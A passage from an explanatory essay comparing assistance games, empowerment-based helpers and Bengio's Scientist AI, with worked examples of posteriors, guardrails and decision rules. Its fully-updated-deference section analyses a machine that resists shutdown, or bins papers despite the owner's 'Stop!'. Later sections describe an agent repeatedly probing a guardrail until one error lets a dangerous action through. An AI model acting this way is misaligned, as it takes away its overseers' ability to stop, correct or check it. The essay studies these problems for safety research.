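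The method has a model propose several readings of the request and, for each one, a probability for every possible next action. Suppose two readings are equally likely, and the first calls for booking flight A while the second calls for booking flight B. The model then has one bit of uncertainty, all of it about what the customer wants, so it should ask her. If both readings instead give A and B equal probability, the model still has one bit of uncertainty, but none of it is about what she wants, so it should check the airline's system. With a small model, this method completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for a version that could only ask, 22.9% for one that could only check, and 17.4% for one that did neither.

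The distinction is useful for deciding where to look for evidence, but it doesn't require two kinds of probability. A doctor can ask a patient where it hurts and send a blood sample to the laboratory, then use the same kind of probability to reason about the answer and the test result. Li and colleagues themselves treat the two parts as practical labels for where to look.

A machine that has inferred a posterior over a user's goals must still decide how to act on it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistance game in ordinary language. The assistant keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean and asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds that of acting at once. In household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while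 a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the assistant often found no benefit in asking first. The same posterior can therefore lead to different behavior, depending on the penalties someone has set for asking and for mistakes.

### Whether a model's probabilities agree with each other

All these assistants use a language model or another network to produce probabilities for hidden goals. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests whether such probabilities fit together, using the rule that an overall probability must equal the average over the hidden possibilities:

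P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

In one item, newspapers with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The hidden variable z is whether one of the newspapers is careful, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asks for each number in a separate conversation and compares the model's direct answer for P(X), the probability that the plant closes, with the value its other answers imply. If the model gave 0.39 directly and its other answers implied 0.307, the gap would be about 0.37 in log-odds.

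Some items appear in three wordings. This separates answers that merely wobble from contradictions that remain however the question is put.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
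| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

(The second column gives more weight to large gaps and covers fewer items, so it can exceed the first. For Opus, Grok and GLM, the persistent gap could be zero.)

The two best models' answers were inconsistent by less than two percentage points on average. The gaps were much larger when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts, reaching 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't reduce them.

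None of the items concerned what anyone wants, but the same problem could affect a posterior over objectives. With a gap of 0.37, an assistant might get 0.60 for "she prefers food" by one route and 0.51 by another. Asking repeatedly and averaging would help with a model like GLM, whose answers mostly vary from one attempt to the next, but not with Gemini. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the errors differ from item to item. Breaking the question into parts isn't a reliable fix, since for every model the direct answer was closer to the truth at least as often as the answer implied by the parts.

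A large gap is still a useful warning. When the gap was above 0.5, a model's direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth as when it was at most 0.1. This helps with objectives because nobody has an answer key for them. But a small gap doesn't show that the posterior is right, because two predictors with opposite priors about the tea drinker can both have a gap of zero.

The Scientist AI's training would penalize contradictions of this kind. The seven models had no such training, so their scores show what developers can expect from existing models but provide little evidence about Bengio's design.

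### Helping without inferring a goal

Some assistants help people without estimating θ at all. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, have the machine increase a person's empowerment, which is how much her actions influence what happens later. They measure it by the mutual information between her present action and a future state, or the average of

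log[P(future state | her action, present state) / P(future state | present state)]

If a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors, she has one bit of influence when the doors lead to different rooms and none when both lead to the same corridor. A machine can increase her influence by clearing a blocked doorway, without knowing which room she wants.

In a simulated cramped kitchen, a helper of this kind scored 91 with a simulated cook. A helper that tried to infer the cook's reward scored 39, and one that moved at random scored 69. Inferring an objective badly can evidently be worse than not inferring one at all, although the success of AssistanceZero shows that inference can also work.

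*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. A language model estimates how predictable each stretch of a program is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

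These results don't refute the representation or inference claims, since a helper may succeed without using objectives that a machine could have learned. Ellis and colleagues call empowerment a special case of assistance games that uses empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward, but they assume that the person's possible rewards cover all states evenly, which is a prior over θ that the machine never updates.

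The results do count against the simplest form of the design claim. The programming assistant acts using a good model of what people will type, but it doesn't act on a posterior over their objectives. So two machines that both act can differ in whether they use such a posterior, as well as in how much information they have.

Empowerment doesn't avoid normative assumptions either. Someone who chooses evenly among four curtain colours has two bits of influence, while someone who chooses evenly between taking her medicine and not taking it has one, so the measure gives more weight to the choice of curtains. An assistant that took over whatever people predictably do might light a smoker's next cigarette. Myers and colleagues also point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that stops them from having one for that reason. To make an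 exception, the assistant would have to infer that they want a child, which is the kind of inference its designers hoped to avoid.

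## Whether acting on the posterior is the only remaining difference

An empowering assistant can act without a posterior over people's objectives, so the design claim can only apply to machines that have one. To test the design claim, suppose that the representation and inference claims hold in full. An assistance-game robot and a Scientist AI then share a world model with a variable for everything people want, and both have learned the same, correct posterior. If the design claim is right, the two machines differ only in whether they act on that posterior.

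### Four rules for one posterior

In section 2, a robot tidying a study gave a probability of 0.8 that the owner wanted some papers and, independently, 0.5 that they were the only copies. To decide what to do, it also needs a value for each outcome. Suppose throwing the papers out is worth 1 if she doesn't want them, 0 if she wants them but has another copy, and −10 if she wants them and has no other copy. Leaving them is worth 0. Asking her first subtracts 0.1 and tells the robot whether she wants them.

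Throwing the papers out is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.8 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 0.2 chance that she doesn't want them and it can throw them out, so asking is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A robot that maximizes expected value therefore asks.

If further evidence lowers the probability that she wants the papers to 0.01, throwing them out is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 and asking is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, so the robot throws them out without asking. With these values, it throws them out when the probability is below 0.02, asks when it is between 0.02 and 0.9, and leaves them alone when it is above 0.9.

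A guardrail might instead block any action with more than a 0.001 chance of destroying the only copy of something the owner wants. In the second case that chance is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the guardrail blocks the action that the maximizer would take. It would block it no matter how much the owner wanted a tidy study, because its threshold doesn't depend on the benefits.

The designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* check a system against a specification that people write. A specification might forbid a robot from destroying any paper that has no copy. Throwing the papers out would then break the rule with probability 0.5, and no evidence about what the owner wants could change that probability.

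| Decision rule | She wants them with probability 0.8 | She wants them with probability 0.01 | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | Ask | Throw them out | The value of every outcome and the cost of asking |
| Block an action if harm is too likely | Block (0.4) | Block (0.005) | A definition of harm and a threshold |
| Enforce a specification about copies | Block (0.5) | Block (0.5) | The specification and an acceptable risk |
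| Report the probability | 0.8 | 0.01 | A question |

The first three rules all affect what happens to the papers, but they lead to different actions. "Acting on the posterior" therefore covers several designs, and each needs something from people that the posterior doesn't contain.

Even two guardrails can give different results. Suppose the study's roof leaks, so that if the robot leaves the papers there, there is a 0.004 chance that the only copy of something someone wants will be ruined. Throwing the papers away raises the chance of harm to 0.005. A fixed limit of 0.001 rules out both options. But the log-odds of harm rise by only 0.22, so the guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper, if set to tolerate anything less than a doubling of the odds, would let the robot throw the papers away.

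Small risks can also add up. If the robot throws out 100 bundles of papers, each with an independent 0.0009 chance of causing harm, each passes the fixed limit, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 9%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for everything the system does during its deployment. They acknowledge that meeting the limit on each answer doesn't guarantee meeting the overall one, and suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers. A maximizer doesn't need a separate budget, because it can add up the expected losses.

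A blocked robot also needs something else to do. Bengio and colleagues say that a guarded agent should have a conservative default. In the study, the default could be to ask, which leaves the robot 0.05 worse off than throwing the papers out at once but avoids the risk.

### The specification and the posterior

A specification about copies keeps the human objective, θ, out of the posterior, but in an assistance game every new observation can change the robot's estimate of it. This difference would remain even if both systems only approved or rejected other people's plans.

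A defender of the reduction can reply that a specification could mention what people want. If it forbids the robot to destroy anything the owner wants, the robot has to estimate what she wants, so it needs the posterior over θ again. That is correct, but it means that whoever writes the specification decides how much of the objective to leave open to evidence. They may prefer a rule about copies because a clever system can't get around it by reinterpreting the owner's wishes.

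In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Bengio explained why he doesn't rely on a formal specification. He said the main approach to AI that is safe by design needs a formula that equals 1 if harm happens and 0 otherwise, and he thinks writing one is essentially impossible for matters involving people and society. His system would instead weigh several interpretations of a description in ordinary language (see section 5). The Scientist AI thus lies between the other two designs, because people choose what counts as harm, as in a specification, but the system remains uncertain about what they meant.

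### Fully updated deference

In the second case, the robot is 99% sure that the owner doesn't want the papers. She sees it carrying them to the bin and shouts "Stop!" If the robot is a maximizer, it treats the shout as evidence. If it expects her to shout with probability 0.9 when she wants the papers and 0.05 when she doesn't, the probability that she wants them rises to 0.15, so it stops and asks. But if it thinks she is nervous and would shout half the time even over rubbish, the probability rises only to 0.018. That is still below 0.02, so it puts the papers in the bin despite her shout.

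Yudkowsky and his colleagues call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that has three equally probable theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, which suggests that the first theory is wrong. The machine can then pick one of the other two, with an even chance of being right, or make half of each and get half the possible value for certain.

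Letting the programmer switch the machine off may be better than either. People know what they want, so even if they achieve only 60% of what the machine could, the result is worth 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a guess. With 100 equally likely theories left, a guess would be worth only 0.01, and the case for accepting shutdown would be much stronger. An uncertain objective is attractive as a safety measure because it gives the machine this reason to accept shutdown.

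But the machine can also resist being switched off, find out which theory is right, and then act on that theory. If finding out lowers the payoff by 0.05, this option is worth 0.95. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist from the start, so its uncertainty leads it to investigate but not to accept being switched off.

This may not matter much if the machine discovers what people want, but it does matter when all the machine's hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the owner doesn't want the papers but does want the study left exactly as her late husband kept it, and none of the robot's hypotheses include that wish. The robot asks whether she wants the papers, she truthfully answers no, and it throws them out. It then treats all her further protests as mistakes.

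Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in the same post. Russell objected that the machine in the example is certain of something false, which could only happen if its designers had given the truth a prior probability of zero. Suppose the robot in the study starts with a probability of 0.001 that she wants the room untouched, and that she would shout nine times in ten if she does and one time in a hundred if she doesn't. One shout raises the probability to about 8%, and a second raises it to 89%. If the prior were zero, the probability would stay at zero however often she shouted.

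Russell also argued that a machine would rather announce its plan and let people switch it off than go ahead, unless it already knew what they would decide. If the owner objects exactly when she wants the papers, announcing the plan without any penalty is worth 0.99, compared with 0.94 for throwing them out. The robot goes ahead only because consulting her subtracts 0.1. Yudkowsky replied that a machine likewise stops looking for evidence when more evidence isn't worth what it takes to get, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that by then, any rule people currently know how to state for learning values would have settled on an average far from what they value. Russell thought that a small error might be harmless, since a machine whose objective gave people 99.9% of the achievable value would still do far better than they could alone. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the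 two seemed to disagree about whether the machine could end up with a model of human values that nobody could correct.

A defender of assistance games can also deny that refusing an order is always bad. A good nurse, for example, won't let a delirious patient pull out his drip. If a machine's hypotheses include the truth and it reasons well, it will resist only when resisting is better for the person. This reply seems right, so the problem largely disappears if the inference claim holds in full. But people want a machine to accept shutdown as a safeguard in case its designers got something wrong, such as how often a nervous owner shouts. An uncertain objective can't provide this safeguard, because the machine uses the same faulty assumptions to interpret the order to stop.

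The decision rule therefore matters more than the word "only" in the design claim suggests. A predictor with the same false picture of the owner would also give a probability of 0.018 and be just as wrong, but the papers would still be on the desk. She could read the number and ignore it. People could also have a predictor learn their wishes first and inspect its conclusions before letting any machine act on them.

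### Who chooses the evidence

The two designs won't have the same posterior for long. The robot asks, and its probability that the owner wants the papers goes from 0.8 to 0 or 1. The predictor's stays at 0.8 until someone gives it more data. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, explains that the system does no experiments and has no desire to understand more than it can deduce from past data.

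People can gather evidence for a world model to use, and the model can advise them on what to gather. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to suggest experiments, favouring those that would most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Humans would then run or simulate the experiments. Choosing evidence by this standard, called information gain, can lead to different choices from those an assistance-game robot would make by its own standard.

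Suppose the robot in the first case could either ask the owner whether she wants the papers or search a drawer for another copy, and that either action reduces utility by 0.1. Searching provides more information but is less useful. There is an even chance of another copy, so searching provides one bit, while asking provides about 0.72 bits because her answer is more predictable. If there is a copy, throwing the papers out is worth 0.2, and if there isn't, the robot leaves them. Searching is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, compared with 0.1 for asking.

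So a system whose goal is to understand the study searches the drawer, while one whose goal is to help tidy it asks the question. Over months of such choices, the first would learn more about the world in general, and the second would learn more about whatever its owner's decisions depend on.

A defender of the design claim could say that asking is an action, so this is still just the difference between acting and not acting. That is fair, but then the claim is only a comparison of the designs at a single moment. Choosing experiments also gives the Scientist AI a little of the agency it is supposed to lack. Bengio and colleagues worry that it might propose tampering with the source of its information, and would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider. They would also use a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals.

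### Training that ignores consequences

The Scientist AI differs most clearly in how it gets its posterior. As a rule, its training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rule also bars developers from comparing saved versions of the network in use and keeping the one whose answers led to the best results.

A predictor that leads to fewer accidents may not be reporting a posterior. Suppose owners rate it by how things turn out, and a lost paper makes them much angrier than a cluttered study. A version that reports 0.05 when the evidence supports 0.01 will lead to fewer lost papers and get better ratings. But its number includes a judgement about how bad a loss would be, and a reader can't separate that judgement from the evidence.

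The 2026 paper states the requirement, which it calls consequence invariance, as a symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling that swaps possible futures which the prior treats as equally likely, without changing the past. If J(Q) is the training score of a predictor Q, the rule requires

J(σQ) = J(Q)

so training can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of these futures instead of the other.

The marker from section 9, which a predictor could steer without ever being wrong, shows what the symmetry can exclude. If left and right are mirror images, a predictor that respects the symmetry and pulls the marker right at −3 must pull it equally hard to the left at +3. It therefore can't drive the marker to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull right at both places. It could still drive the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap, and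 also say that the symmetry requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour alone.

Their safety theorem shows why they want the rule. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training losses, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The ban on training for consequences is their main reason to expect a small C, but nobody can calculate either number in practice. They also expect a small R only for harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones. One ordinary mistake is enough to lose the owner's papers, so the theorem gives her little assurance that they are safe.

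The rule is a difference between the existing proposals, but the two designs could in principle share it. An assistance-game robot is scored by a reward that depends on what happens, and AssistanceZero broke the rule by learning from such a reward while playing with simulated people. But an assistance game describes a problem and doesn't specify how to train a machine to solve it. Designers could train one network only to predict, including predicting what people want, and have a separate planner act on its output. The posterior would then come from the same kind of training as the Scientist AI's.

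### How little it takes to make an agent

Critics of the Scientist AI worry about the opposite problem, that almost nothing separates it from an agent. A program that rates chess moves for people to read is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if a second program plays the highest-rated move, even though the first program hasn't changed. Similarly, someone could use the predictor to estimate how likely the owner is to be pleased by each thing a robot might do with her papers, and have the robot do whatever gets the highest probability.

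This supports the design claim, since a few lines of code would turn one design into something very similar to the other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could make the Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps without meaning to, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. Adding the results to the next question would make the system aware of its situation. They propose that another copy of the Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, and say that laws and treaties are also needed.

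Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that users of a public version shouldn't be able to ask how agents would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. That would block the simplest way of building an agent. But if the restriction were read broadly, it would also block questions about how the owner would react to losing her papers, and answering such questions is much of what a model of human objectives is good for.

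The few lines of code also have to specify a goal, which the phrase "acting on the posterior" leaves out. The predictor has variables for whether the owner is pleased now, whether she will be pleased in a year and how much she would pay to get her papers back. A helper might maximize one of the first two and a blackmailer the third, using the same posterior. An assistance game makes θ the thing to maximize from the start, but in the Scientist AI θ is one variable among many.

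A better answer to the chess example is that an agent is dangerous because its outputs adapt to whatever will bring about its goal. A machine whose goal was to get rid of the papers would tell an owner who follows its advice that she probably doesn't need them, and tell an owner who always does the opposite that she probably does. A predictor trained only for accuracy would give both owners the same probability of needing them (leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions). It would do so even if a second program acted on its predictions, so a predictor that someone uses in an agent is different from one that has goals of its own.

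By 2026, Bengio wanted to build the agent himself. In the interview, the host mentioned the criticism that the predictor would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio agreed that people can make a policy out of an honest predictor by asking it which actions would achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. He described an agentic Scientist AI as his next research step after the guardrail. The 2026 paper's guarantees cover only the predictor's own misalignment, and the paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

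The main danger in this step is that a posterior accurate enough to report may not be accurate enough for a powerful optimizer to act on. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one in every 1,000 dangerous actions, and its mistakes are independent. If people rarely propose dangerous actions, hardly any will get through. But a program that keeps trying different dangerous actions until one passes has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Bengio described the same problem with training a policy separately from its guardrail, because the policy could learn to find the guardrail's errors much as people find jailbreaks.

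His remedy is to train one neural network jointly on both jobs, so that the policy never learns to optimize hard where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The system would also estimate how far to trust each of its probabilities and reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the agentic version would probably need as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero could provide.
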